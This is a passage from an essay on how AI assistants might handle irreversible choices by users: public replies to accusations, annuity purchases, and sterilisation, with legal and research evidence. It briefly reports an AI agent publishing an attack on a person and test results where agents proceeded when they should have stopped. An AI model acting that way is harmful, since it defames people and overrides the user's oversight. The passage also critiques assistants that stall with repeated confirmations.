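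Before publishing factual claims about a person, an assistant could ask that person to respond to them, as journalists do. It shouldn't need the person's consent, because a dishonest landlord or a violent husband could then block any criticism. Contacting the person first can't be a universal rule either, since even warning a violent husband could be dangerous. Assistants could still check accusations against evidence and refuse to publish invented details about anyone, whether or not the user approves.

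Relying on an agent's own caution instead of such rules would be unwise, because models in the *AgentAbstain* tests often went ahead when they should have stopped. Shambaugh wants the law to make operators liable for their agents and to require that agents be traceable to their operators. These measures would not undo an attack, but they would give operators more reason to read their agents' posts.

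### When waiting does harm

A delay would have been bad for Shambaugh himself. He spent hours on the day of the attack writing his reply, because he wanted to establish his version before the agent's could spread. He believes this worked, at least for the time being. Nobody can know what would have happened if he had waited, but an assistant that held every heated post until morning would have left the accusation unanswered overnight.

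The harm from delaying a public reply depends on how quickly people read the statement it answers. Suppose 10,000 people will see a false accusation within a week, 6,000 of them in the first twelve hours. Few will see it during the ten minutes a friend takes to check the reply, but if the writer waits overnight, about 6,000 will have read only one side of the story. Economists use "the value of waiting" for the benefit of deciding later, with more information. For an overnight delay, that value is small or negative because most of the harm happens while the writer waits.

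Often only part of a statement is urgent. Someone accused of theft can post a two-sentence denial tonight, promising a fuller statement, and write the rest after a night's sleep. An assistant could suggest this split. It could also ask whether waiting until tomorrow would make anything worse. Even an angry person can often answer that question well, because it concerns deadlines and readers rather than their own future feelings. If asked, the curator would have had to admit that nothing in her letter needed to go out that night.

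Delay can do harm even when there is no deadline, because people don't always make better decisions when they are calmer. A nurse who discovers that her ward has falsified its records may want to report it publicly while she is still furious. By morning she may be thinking about her mortgage and decide to say nothing, and she may be ashamed of that for years. An assistant that keeps asking whether she is sure, and treats silence as a no, makes this outcome more likely. She could guard against it before she goes to bed, for example by telling the assistant to publish at noon unless she has found a mistake in the facts.

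## Large financial commitments: suitability questions and the right to cancel

The buyer of a life annuity gives an insurer a lump sum from her savings, and the insurer pays her an income until she dies. Once a short cancellation period ends, she usually can't get the lump sum back. She may be calm and well informed when she buys, choose sensibly, and still wish three years later that she had chosen something else.

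Suppose a retired bus driver, aged 66, asks an AI assistant to help her buy an annuity, and an insurer offers her €6,500 a year for €100,000. (These figures are invented and leave out interest, tax and inflation.) The payments will add up to the price after about 15.4 years, when she is 81. If she lives to receive 25 payments, they will total €162,500. If she dies just after the third, she will have received €19,500.

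The insurer can't just offer to undo the contract if her health fails. It can afford to pay people who live to 95 because others die early and it keeps the rest of their lump sums. If buyers could take that money back after a bad diagnosis, the insurer would have to offer everyone less than €6,500 from the start. Railway could delay its deletions by 48 hours without making its storage worse, but a right to leave an annuity at any time would reduce the income that people buy it for.

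### What questions can find out

The assistant can learn a lot by asking the driver. Some insurers pay more to people in poor health, so if she forgets to mention a heart condition, she may accept too low an income for life. If her husband would struggle without her income, she could buy a joint annuity, which pays less each year but continues until both have died. She may want to leave money to her daughter, or her other pensions may already cover her bills, and either would be a reason to buy a smaller annuity. She knows her own circumstances, so her answers should be about as reliable as Crane's would have been if the agent had asked about his database.

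None of these questions would reveal an illness that a doctor will diagnose when she is 69. The assistant could ask how she would feel about the annuity if she fell seriously ill, and she might accept that risk, since she is healthy and her mother lived to 93. Three years later, after the annuity has paid her €19,500, she learns that she has a year to live. She would much rather have the other €80,500, to pay for care at home and help her daughter buy a flat. Her answers were honest, and the annuity may have been a good choice given what anyone knew at the time.

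### The questions advisers must ask

EU law requires financial advisers to ask about many of the same things. The main rules are in Article 25 of MiFID II, the EU's law on investment services. Before recommending an investment, a firm must find out what the client knows about that type of product and her experience with it. It must also ask about her finances, including her ability to bear losses, and her objectives, including her tolerance for risk. It must then recommend something suitable and explain in writing, normally before the transaction, how the advice fits her circumstances. MiFID II covers investments such as shares and funds. Most annuities come under insurance law, but an annuity adviser needs much the same information.

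A client can answer some suitability questions better than others. She can look up her savings and debts, but her tolerance for risk is harder to report because it partly depends on how she will behave in a situation she may never have been in. A questionnaire might ask what she would do if her investments lost a fifth of their value, and she may answer when she is calm and prices have been rising for years.

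A firm could test such a question by waiting for prices to fall. Suppose 100 clients had said they would keep their investments, and 70 did. The question would then have predicted behaviour correctly for 70% of them. Their answer accuracy, the q of the walnut-tree calculation, could be higher or lower than 70%, because it depends on what they later wish they had done. Some of the 30 who sold may regret selling once prices recover, and some of the 70 who held on may wish they had sold. Article 25 obliges firms to collect and use the answers, but it sets no minimum for how well those answers must predict either behaviour or later wishes.

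A single score for risk tolerance would also be a poor guide to an annuity. A cautious person has good reason to buy one if she fears outliving her savings, and good reason not to if she fears leaving her children nothing. If the assistant asks the driver only whether she is cautious, it can't tell which she fears. It would do better to ask whether she would mind running short of money at 90 more than dying at 69 with most of her savings gone. She can answer that without predicting her health, though she may be forming the preference as she speaks.

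When two people will live on the same money, the firm also has to decide whom to ask. *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, part of the detailed EU rules that the UK kept after Brexit, requires a firm advising a group of people to have a recorded policy on whom it will assess and who will supply the information. The driver may be happy to give up the lump sum for a higher income, but her husband, who is likely to outlive her, would be the one to regret it.

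Article 25 lets a firm that only carries out orders sell simple products, such as listed shares, without checking whether they are appropriate for the client, as long as the client took the initiative and the firm warned her that it wouldn't check. A user who tells an AI agent to buy shares through such a service might therefore complete the purchase without anyone asking about her finances.

The European Parliament voted 300 to 286 on November 12, 2026 to reject a directive that would have significantly changed suitability requirements, according to *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. dpa-AFX's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* reports that members can still suggest amendments and vote again. The existing suitability questions apply in the meantime.

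### A few weeks in which to cancel

The law lets buyers correct a mistake by cancelling some financial purchases within a short time. A buyer can reread the contract at home, discover that it doesn't do what she thought, and withdraw, even if she answered some questions incorrectly before buying.

The European Union's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023) sets the current rules for financial contracts made at a distance, for example online or by telephone. The final text, issued by the Council of the European Union (2023), gives consumers 14 calendar days to withdraw without penalty and without giving a reason, or 30 days for personal pensions. The period starts when they make the contract or when they receive its terms and the required information, whichever is later. If the information never arrives, they have 12 months and 14 days, but there is no time limit if the trader didn't tell them about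 the right to withdraw. The trader must return their money within 30 days, less a proportionate charge for any service already provided.

If another EU law sets a withdrawal period for a particular product, that period applies instead, so the driver's assistant has to check which law covers her annuity. Under the UK's separate rules, buyers of life insurance policies, including pension annuities, have generally had 30 days to cancel.

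The EU right to cancel doesn't cover products whose price moves with financial markets, such as shares, fund units and foreign exchange. If it did, a buyer could wait two weeks, keep the shares if they had risen and return them if they had fallen, leaving the seller with the loss. A right to leave an annuity after a bad diagnosis would create the same problem. Insurers can afford a window of a few weeks because few buyers will learn anything new about their health in that time.

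Withdrawing should also have become easier. De Smedt, in *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*, explains that since June 19, 2026, traders who sell to consumers through websites or apps must provide a prominent online withdrawal function. The directive requires the function to have a label such as "withdraw from contract here" and to stay available throughout the withdrawal period. The consumer identifies the contract, then presses a second button to confirm, which guards against cancelling by accident. That precaution is sensible because withdrawing can be final too. If annuity rates have fallen since the driver bought hers, she may not be able to get €6,500 a year again.

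The button makes it easier for her to withdraw, but she still has to change her mind within the period. If she received the required information less than a day before committing herself, the directive requires the trader to remind her, one to seven days afterwards, that she can withdraw. If the trader uses a chatbot or automated adviser, she can also ask to deal with a person before she buys, and in justified cases afterwards.

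### Why so few people cancel

Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, traces American rules on cancellation periods to a British hire-purchase law of 1964. American lawmakers worried about door-to-door salesmen who wore people down until they signed, and hoped three days would be long enough for the pressure to fade.

Sovern's assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses in 2010, mostly home improvement contractors, to find out whether buyers use these rights. Of the 200 that agreed to answer questions, 155 said they gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. More than a third of those 155 reported that buyers never cancelled within the three days, and another 29% reported that fewer than 1% did. Only 3% of the businesses reported that at least a tenth of their buyers cancelled.

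The survey probably gives a fair picture of those businesses, but others may differ. Nearly nine in ten of the firms called declined to take part, and Sovern suspects that the most aggressive sellers were among them. Some respondents may also have forgotten cancellations or been embarrassed to admit them. However, an earlier survey of consumers also suggests that few buyers cancel. In 1981, researchers working for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, questioned more than 1,400 people, many of whom had recently bought something covered by its three-day rule. None had used it to cancel.

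Satisfaction explains some of the low cancellation rates. In the 1981 survey, 78% of buyers were very satisfied, and only seven people said they had been dissatisfied before the product arrived. For 82% of buyers, it arrived after the three-day cancellation period, so they had to decide whether to cancel before seeing what they had bought. Sovern compares the cancellation rates with returns to ordinary shops, which came to nearly 9% of sales in 2012. He warns that the figures aren't strictly comparable, partly because shop returns include unwanted gifts, but customers can judge a product much better once they have it than when they have only a contract.

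Other buyers don't know about the right or don't think about it. In Sovern's survey, 53% of the sellers who gave only a written notice said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. The difference was statistically significant, but the sellers had chosen whether to mention the right. Those who did may have been more honest in other ways, or more willing to admit to cancellations. One seller said he avoided the subject because raising it might give customers the idea of cancelling.

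Buying something can also make people want to keep it. Sovern describes an experiment in which researchers gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap them. About nine in ten people in each group kept what they had been given. Psychologists call this the endowment effect, and it may help explain a finding from Australia. Consumer Action's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* found that people who had signed a large finance contract for poor educational software were very unlikely to cancel within the ten days allowed.

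Sovern hasn't settled on one explanation for why consumers rarely cancel. In a 2024 Marketplace interview, *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind*, he suggests that businesses may have responded to the right by offering better deals, or that the right may not be doing any good. He also told The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014) that consumers often realise too late that they want to cancel. This last explanation matters most for annuities. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 buyers will eventually wish they had chosen differently, 85 because of something that happens after the first month and 15 because they misunderstood the contract. If five of those 15 notice their mistake in time, the cancellation rate will be 0.5%. Better notices could raise it to 1.5% at most, and the cancellation period still wouldn't help the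 other 85.

The assistant could help the 15. In the second week, it could ask the driver to say in her own words what her daughter will receive if she dies next year. If she answers "whatever is left of the €100,000", she has misunderstood the annuity and still has time to cancel. This question should work better than another notice about her rights, because it tests the belief that would lead her to regret the purchase. Repeatedly asking whether she is sure would be worse. The directive lets EU countries restrict certain manipulative practices, and its list includes repeatedly asking consumers to make a choice they have already made.

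Lawmakers could also put the delay before the commitment. Sovern recounts that in 1968, a member of Congress proposed requiring lenders to give borrowers the key facts at least three days before taking a claim on their home. Congress instead gave borrowers three days to cancel afterwards. A borrower who does nothing is therefore bound, which would not have been the case under the original proposal.

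### Committing in parts

The driver can also protect herself by making less of the decision final. She could spend half her savings on an annuity and keep the rest. She could pay for a guarantee that the insurer will continue the payments to her heirs for a fixed period if she dies early. Or she could live on her savings for three years and buy the annuity at 69.

The table compares these choices using invented prices. The guarantee lasts ten years and lowers her income to €6,250. If she buys half an annuity, she receives €3,250 a year and takes another €3,250 a year from her savings for as long as they last. If she waits, she takes €6,500 a year from her savings, then spends the remaining €80,500 on an annuity at 69. She can expect fewer payments at that age, so the insurer offers her 7% of the price each year instead of 6.5%, which gives her €5,635. The totals include money that goes to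 her heirs.

| Choice at 66 | Total if she dies after 3 years | Total if she lives for 25 years | Savings she could still spend if she fell ill after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full annuity | €19,500 | €162,500 | None |
| Half annuity | €59,750 | €131,250 | €40,250 |
| Full annuity with a ten-year guarantee | €62,500 | €156,250 | None |
| Annuity bought at 69 | €100,000 | about €143,500 | €80,500 |

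The guarantee adds €43,000 to the total if she dies after three years and takes only €6,250 from it if she lives for 25, but the extra money goes to her heirs. If she learns at 69 that she has a year to live, the insurer will keep paying her €6,250 a year, and she still won't be able to use the original €100,000 to pay for care. Keeping half of the savings is therefore better for someone who may need a large sum herself, and the guarantee is better for someone whose main worry is her family.

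If she keeps half and lives a long time, her savings will run out after about 15.4 years, and her income will drop by half at 82. Interest would delay this, and bad investments would bring it forward. She has avoided the worst outcomes of both a full annuity and no annuity, but whatever happens, she will probably wish she had put more into either the annuity or her savings.

Deferral protects her best against an illness that appears in the first three years, but not against one that appears in the fourth, after she has handed over the money. If she stays well, the delay leaves her with €865 less income every year, though interest on her savings would reduce the difference. Annuity rates could also fall. If the insurer offered her only 6% when she was 69, she would receive €4,830 a year. Like leaving the walnut tree for another summer, deferral postpones an irreversible decision. The homeowner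 was certain to learn something from a summer in the shade, but the driver may learn little from three healthy years about her health in the fourth.

None of these arrangements requires her to know when she will die. The assistant can show her the table and ask which of the bad results she could accept. Her answer will depend on her priorities and her family. She may still choose badly, but a mistake would affect only part of the money, or only a few years' income.

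### When an agent makes the payment

An AI agent that can pay could carry out the whole purchase. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol in 2025 to give agents, shops and payment companies a common way to handle such purchases. Its announcement, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open and secure standard for agentic payments*, raises the questions of how to prove that a user authorised a particular purchase and who should be accountable when an agent gets one wrong.

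AP2 deals with this through signed records called mandates. Under *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent puts together a purchase, and the shop signs a description of it. A Checkout Mandate then proves to the shop that the agent may buy those items, and a Payment Mandate proves to the payment companies that it may pay for them. The user gives her approval on a screen controlled by ordinary software, because the designers treat the agent as a possible attacker.

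A buyer can approve an AI agent's purchase in two ways. In the direct mode, she sees the final purchase and signs to approve it. In the autonomous mode, she signs a set of limits in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent completes the purchase without her. The shop and the payment companies must use fixed code, not a language model, to check that the purchase stays within her limits.

An earlier version of AP2 also let shops require a clarifying question. In its example, a user tells an agent to buy two concert tickets for up to $1,000, as close to the stage as possible. Three kinds of seat fit the request, so the shop can either require the user to come back and pick one or sell her the cheapest of them without asking. The designers expect shops to weigh the sales they might lose by asking against the complaints and returns they might get if they don't.

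These records show what the user approved, but they don't give her a right to reverse it. Version 0.2 describes how to check the mandates as evidence in a dispute, but leaves resolving the dispute to others. The earlier version included a table of common disputes as a non-binding guide. If an agent buys an item that violates the user's signed limits, the mandate is evidence in her favor. If it picks blue shoes instead of red and she approves the final order without noticing, her signature is evidence that she agreed to blue. PayPal expects the mandates to protect merchants better in disputes. This is probably right, and some of that protection will be against users who approved a mistake.

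Suppose the driver had used such a system to buy her annuity. The records would prove an error if she had set a limit requiring payments that rise with prices and the agent had bought an annuity with fixed payments. But if the agent had bought exactly what she asked for and she fell ill three years later, the records would show only that she had agreed to the purchase.

The law would give her the right to cancel in the first few weeks, whether or not anyone had made a mistake. But an agent could make that right harder to use. If it bought the annuity overnight and filed the insurer's documents where she never looked, she might not learn about the cancellation period until it had passed. She could argue that the period hadn't started because she had never received the documents, and the insurer could reply that her agent had received them for her.

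## Medical procedures: sterilisation, decision aids and later regret

The retired driver could put half her savings into an annuity and keep the rest, but a patient can't limit her commitment to sterilisation in the same way. In female sterilisation, the surgeon ties, cuts or removes the fallopian tubes, which carry eggs to the womb. It is a useful case because surgeons intend it to be permanent, doctors should counsel patients beforehand, and researchers have followed some patients for 14 years to see whether they regretted it.

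A second operation can sometimes rejoin the fallopian tubes, though not if the surgeon has removed them, and some women can still have a child through in vitro fertilisation. *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023* (Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues, 2026) analysed six rounds of a national survey and found that only 0.6% of the women who wanted a reversal had had one.

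Suppose a 28-year-old woman, pregnant with her third child, asks an AI assistant to help her decide whether to have her tubes tied after the birth. She and her husband agree that three children are enough. The assistant can ask what she wants now, but whether she chose well will depend on what she thinks at 35 or 42.

### How many women regret the operation

The longest follow-up comes from the US Collaborative Review of Sterilization (CREST), which tracked women at several medical centres. *Poststerilization regret* (Hillis et al., 1999) covers 11,232 women sterilised between 1978 and 1987 at ages 18 to 44. It estimates a 20.3% chance that a woman aged 30 or younger at the time of the operation would express regret in a follow-up interview within 14 years, compared with 5.9% for older women.

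Age explains only part of that gap. Regret was 3.4 times as likely in the younger group before adjustment, but only 1.9 times as likely after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the women.

Among the younger women, regret also depended on how recently they had given birth. The rate was 22.3% for those who had the operation within a year of their youngest child's birth, 16.2% after two to three years, and 8.3% after eight years or more. The 28-year-old is therefore in one of the groups most likely to regret the operation. According to *Age and Risk of Sterilization Regret*, an article for clinicians, unmarried and non-white women in CREST were also more likely to regret it.

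Within this younger group, women who had no children had the lowest rate, at 6.3%. This weakens the case for refusing to sterilise childless young women on the grounds that they will change their minds. But in surveys from 2006 to 2019, Chiang and colleagues found that childless women were far more likely than mothers to want a reversal. Childless women made up less than 1% of that sample, so the estimate depends on very few people and doesn't settle the question.

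Studies that follow women for only a year or two miss most of the regret about sterilisation. An early CREST analysis, *Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* (1985), found that 2.0% of 5,022 women regretted the operation after one year and 2.7% after two. The Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, cites a CREST figure of 7% within five years.

In *Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age*, Danvers and Evans (2022) used the same national survey as Chiang and colleagues, which interviews each woman once. They analysed answers that 1,549 women gave between 2015 and 2019, and counted a woman as regretting sterilisation only if she had had a reversal or definitely wanted one. Overall, 10.2% regretted it. The rate was 12.6% among women sterilised between the ages of 21 and 30, and 6.7% among those sterilised later. Chiang and colleagues also counted women who "probably"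 wanted a reversal. Their rate for 2022–2023 was 21.3%, but would have been 13.5% without those women.

| Study | What counted as regret | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| *Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* | Regret two years after the operation | 2.7% |
| Hillis and colleagues | Regret expressed at any follow-up interview within 14 years | 20.3% (aged 30 or younger at operation), 5.9% (older) |
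| Danvers and Evans | Had a reversal or definitely wanted one, when asked once | 10.2% |
| Chiang and colleagues | Definitely or probably wanted a reversal, when asked once in 2022–2023 | 21.3% |

These percentages measure different things. Suppose 8 of 100 women regret the operation after five years and 8 regret it after fourteen, but only 3 regret it both times. A survey in either year would find 8%, while a study that counted everyone who had ever expressed regret would find 13%.

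Wanting a reversal isn't quite the same as regret, either. A woman may want another baby at 36 and still think she was right to be sterilised at 28. Another may regret the operation because it left her in pain, but not want more surgery. Studies of other treatments often use the Decision Regret Scale, which Brehaut and colleagues published in 2003. Patients rate their agreement with five statements, such as that the decision was a wise one, and researchers convert the ratings into a score from 0 (no regret) to 100. The scale would detect the second woman's regret, but her score would still depend on when she was asked.

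Regret can fade, so it matters when women are asked about it. When Danvers and Evans adjusted for other factors, only a woman's age at the interview had a statistically significant association with regret, and older women reported less of it. They may have passed the age at which they would want a baby, or have got used to what they couldn't change. Chiang and colleagues, with a larger sample and a looser definition of regret, found that women who had the operation by 30 still had roughly twice the odds of wanting a reversal. If the 28-year-old would regret the operation when she was 34 but not when she was 45, an assistant trying to match her later wish would have to decide which age to go by.

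### Missing facts and later events

Some women regret sterilisation because they didn't know all the relevant facts when they agreed to it. *A Decision Aid to Support Tubal Sterilization Decision-Making Among Pregnant Women* (Borrero, Mosley and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier survey of women who had had the operation. Nearly half wrongly believed that a reversal could easily restore their fertility, and more than a third thought the tubes would grow back together or unblock themselves within a few years. A quarter didn't know that some reversible methods prevent pregnancy just as well. An assistant could ask the 28-year-old what she believes about these points and correct any mistakes before the operation.

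Other women regret sterilisation because their lives change. *Robot-Assisted Tubal Reanastomosis after Sterilization*, a review of reversal surgery, notes that regret is more common among women who want children with a new partner. *Evaluation of Influencing Factors on Tubal Sterilization Regret* also links a new marriage to requests for reversal. It found that regret was associated with counselling before the operation too, and recommends that doctors inform women fully, so counselling and life changes probably both matter.

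Few studies count the different reasons for regret separately. *Facteurs déterminants le regret après ligature tubaire* (Boufettal, Mahdaoui and Samouh, 2014) is a small exception. It studied 52 women in Morocco who had had a tubal ligation and found that 25 of them regretted it. The paper's percentages imply that 12 gave religious reasons, six had pelvic pain, five wanted more children, and two had since learned of other contraceptives. Doctors had spent very little time explaining the operation to any of the women, and three quarters didn't know about its possible complications.

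A longer conversation could have covered religion, pain and other contraceptives, which account for 20 of those 25 cases. It might not have prevented all 20, since a woman can accept a small risk of pain and still regret the operation if she develops it. A study this small is weak evidence about other hospitals, but a much larger one supports the same conclusion. *Sterilization regret in India* found that about 7% of women regretted the operation, and that poor care contributed more than any other factor the researchers examined.

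In the 1985 analysis of CREST, almost all the characteristics that researchers could identify before the operation were more closely associated with regret after one year than after two. This may be because early regret came mostly from pressure or misunderstanding and later regret from unforeseen events, though two years are too few to establish a trend.

Some later events have warning signs. The Guttmacher Institute's summary reports that women whose relationships involved substantial conflict before the operation were more likely to regret it. The assistant could therefore ask the 28-year-old how things are at home, and whether her husband or anyone else is pressing her to have the operation. If she says the marriage is in trouble, she has a reason to wait. But even if she accurately describes it as happy, she could still be divorced and with a new partner at 34.

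About 80% of the younger women in CREST expressed no regret over 14 years. Because every woman in the study had said yes, this figure measures how often a yes turned out well, and can't be used as q, the accuracy of an answer, for a woman of 28. The study doesn't cover women who said no, or whose doctors refused them, and later wished they had had the operation. As with the walnut tree, an assistant would also need to know how many of the women who would regret the operation say no when asked.

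### The 30-day wait

American law adds a delay for women whose sterilisation is paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The delay was originally meant to stop coercion. Borrero and colleagues explain that the government introduced the rules in the 1970s after a public outcry over its own role in coercive sterilisation, which targeted poor women and those from racial and ethnic minorities. Chiang and colleagues date the consent form to 1976 and write that forced sterilisations of Black, Latina and Indigenous women still affect trust in doctors.

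The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 441.253 Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older* (2021) allows federal funding for a sterilisation only if the patient was at least 21 when consenting and between 30 and 180 days have passed since then. The Code's *§ 50.203 Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older* sets the same wait for other federally funded programmes. In cases of premature birth or emergency abdominal surgery, 72 hours after consent is enough, but a woman who gives birth early must have consented at least 30 days before her due date.

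The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 441.257 Informed consent* also requires whoever takes the patient's consent to describe other methods of birth control, explain the risks and offer to answer her questions. They must tell her that sterilisation is considered irreversible, and that she can withdraw at any time before the procedure without losing her care or benefits. Nobody may take her consent while she is in labour, seeking an abortion or under the influence of alcohol. These exclusions serve the same purpose as holding the curator's letter until morning. The wait comes before the commitment, unlike in the European right to cancel an online contract, so a woman who does nothing keeps her fertility.

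There is little sign that the procedure improves understanding or reduces regret. Chiang and colleagues mention a study in which 34% of people who had reviewed the federal form still thought the operation was reversible, and critics blame the form's difficult language. In their own data, women with Medicaid or similar state insurance were about as likely as privately insured women to want a reversal, after adjustment for income and other factors. This comparison is a weak test because the survey recorded women's insurance at the time of the interview, which could be years after the operation. The wait may also have prevented coercion that surveys of later wishes can't detect.

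The drawbacks of the wait are easier to document. Many women want to be sterilised during their hospital stay for a birth, when they already have a bed and a surgeon nearby. *Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests* estimates that 30–50% of those who ask for the operation go home without it, or more than 350,000 patients a year. Several studies found that the most common reason was the lack of a valid Medicaid consent form. Other reasons include full operating theatres, anaemia and patients postponing the operation or changing their minds, so the wait doesn't explain every case.

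If the 28-year-old has Medicaid and signs the form three weeks before her due date, she can't have the operation when her baby arrives on time. She would have to come back later, with a newborn and two other children to look after. *Neighbourhood socioeconomic position, prenatal care and fulfilment of postpartum permanent contraception* points out that signing early enough depends on access to care during pregnancy. The rule can therefore exclude women who already find it hard to see a doctor, and it doesn't apply to privately insured women.

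### What refusal does

Most women who are sterilised don't report regretting it, and not having the operation can also have permanent consequences. *Outcomes for Women Denied Postpartum Tubal Ligation During the Initial COVID-19 Surge* cites a study of high-risk patients who couldn't get the operation after giving birth. Within 27 months, 17% had become pregnant again. All of them had asked for the operation, though some may have welcomed the pregnancy.

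If 1,000 women aged 30 or younger asked for sterilisation and the CREST figures applied to them, doctors who refused them all would spare about 203 women a regret they would otherwise have expressed at some point, and would overrule about 797 who would have expressed none. Danvers and Evans conclude that doctors should tell patients how unpredictable their future wishes are, but must not refuse on age alone. Borrero and colleagues add that doctors often discourage patients because they expect regret, and that patients experience this as a loss of control over their own lives.

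An intrauterine device or a contraceptive implant works for several years, prevents pregnancy about as well as sterilisation, and can be removed if the woman changes her mind. An assistant should make sure the 28-year-old knows about both. But she may have tried one and hated it, and an assistant that kept returning to the subject would be doing what patients complain about in doctors. It shouldn't treat a reversible method as a neutral default for someone who has understood the alternatives and still wants the operation.

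The American Medical Association and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists want the Medicaid consent process overhauled. Proposals include simplifying the form and shortening or removing the waiting period. Borrero and colleagues first want a proven way to ensure that women understand the operation, and they have tested one possible method.

### How a decision aid works

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that prepares someone for a medical choice. It sets out the decision and the options, including doing nothing where possible. It gives the benefits and harms of each option, often as numbers, such as how many women in 1,000 become pregnant in a year. It also helps the patient work out what matters most to her, for instance by having her rate how important it is to avoid surgery, to avoid hormones and to be able to have another child.

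Borrero and colleagues built a decision aid with videos, a table comparing contraceptives, exercises about values, and questions to check the user's understanding. At the end it produces a summary for her doctor. They tested it with 350 pregnant women who were considering sterilisation and who had Medicaid or qualified for it. Half, chosen at random, used the aid, which took about 14 minutes in English and 18 in Spanish. The others had only their usual care.

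Immediately afterwards, the women who had used the aid answered 76.5% of ten factual questions correctly, compared with 55.6% in the other group. The most important question was whether a doctor can easily reverse the operation. Of the women who had used the aid, 90.1% knew that a doctor cannot, compared with only 39.3% of the others, though many of the others had already received some counselling. By the third trimester, when most women in both groups had spoken to a clinician, 76.0% of the aid's users and 54.4% of the others knew this. The aid still helped, but some of its users had forgotten what they had learned as the operation approached.

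Women who used the aid also reported less decisional conflict, a measure of how uninformed, unsupported or unsure a person feels about a choice. The researchers didn't follow them long enough to measure regret. They cite studies in which people with more decisional conflict later had more regret, but this doesn't establish that reducing conflict reduces regret. For example, a woman who feels torn because her marriage is failing could still regret the decision after the marriage ends, even if the aid made her feel better informed.

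Decision aids add less where ordinary counselling is already good. In the trial *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction*, both groups felt equally well informed. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, patients' average decisional conflict fell from 56.6 to 9.9 after counselling alone, leaving almost nothing for the aid to improve.

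### Better knowledge, but no less regret

The broadest evidence comes from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical trials. Its latest review of the subject, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), combined 209 randomised trials covering 107,698 participants and 71 kinds of decision. The search for trials ran up to March 2022.

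People who used a decision aid scored 11.9 points higher out of 100 on knowledge than those who had usual care, and were almost twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were also 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that fitted their values. For example, if 20 of 100 patients would normally make such a choice, 35 would with an aid. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* reports only moderate confidence in this last result because few of the trials measured it.

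Decision aids hardly changed regret. Across 22 trials with 3,707 participants, the average regret score was 1.23 points lower with an aid, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3.05 points lower to 0.59 higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The reviewers rated this as high-certainty evidence of no difference. They had listed regret as a possible harm, so it is reassuring that making people think harder about their choices didn't leave them more dissatisfied.

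An average can hide a large benefit to a few people, though. Suppose an aid spares 4 patients in every 100 from a serious misunderstanding, and each of them ends up with a regret score of 10 instead of 60. The average for all 100 falls by only 2 points, which is within the review's interval. That would be a minor gain if the treatment were reversible, but after a decision about sterilisation, four women would still have the fertility they wanted. The review also covers many decisions that patients can revise, such as whether to take statins, so its pooled results don't show how much an aid helps before an irreversible operation.

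Even so, the result fits what sterilisation studies suggest about the causes of regret. Decision aids are good at supplying missing facts and helping people apply their present values, but they can't help a patient foresee that she will meet someone new at 34. A patient can also make a well-informed choice with a 5% risk of a bad outcome, have that outcome, and regret the choice more than someone who chose carelessly and was lucky.

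To do as well as a decision aid, an assistant has to do more than ask what the user wants, because about six in ten women in the usual-care group either thought a doctor could easily reverse the operation or didn't know. It should first explain the operation to the 28-year-old, then check her understanding, as with the annuity, by asking what would happen if she wanted a baby in five years.

Asking about her values is worthwhile only after that. The assistant could ask how she would feel if one of her children died or her marriage ended, and if she became pregnant a fourth time after deciding against the operation. Asking about both avoids steering her towards either choice. Her answers may show that she has been assuming her family will stay as it is. Because the women in the trial forgot some of the facts, the assistant should check again shortly before the operation that she knows them.

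### Language models as advisers

Several recent studies test language models in roles like this one, but most measure outcomes much more immediate than regret. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a study from Google, patients talked to a model before seeing a doctor and reported feeling better prepared and more able to manage the visit. The researchers also found that users' ratings of how helpful the guidance was varied independently of its clinical quality, so a patient's satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality of the advice. The researchers leave the effects on health to future research.

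*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on written medical cases rather than real patients. The cases came with or without a sentence about the patient's values, such as caring more about quality of life than its length. The study measured whether this sentence changed the recommended treatment and how aggressive it was on a scale of 1 to 5. An adviser should respond to what a patient says, but even one that does so perfectly will follow preferences that the patient later abandons.

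*Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 189 emergency patients with advanced cancer received written advice from a senior clinician, ChatGPT-5.0 Mini or DeepSeek. The main outcome was how much the advice changed patients' preferences about resuscitation. The models' advice changed preferences about as much as the clinician's, but a changed preference isn't necessarily a better one, and the trial didn't test whether patients ended up with the care they would have wanted. The paper, which had not yet been peer reviewed, also concludes that patients were more satisfied with the models' advice, but its results show no significant difference.

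Talking to a model may influence the values that the conversation is meant to clarify. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that such conversations temporarily shift people's priorities towards personal concerns. The researchers had 200 adults write advice on other people's dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the others read a fixed AI-written response to it. These weren't medical decisions, but if the 28-year-old signs a consent form or has an operation while her priorities have shifted, the consequences will outlast the shift. One way to check would be to ask her again some weeks later, without a long conversation first.

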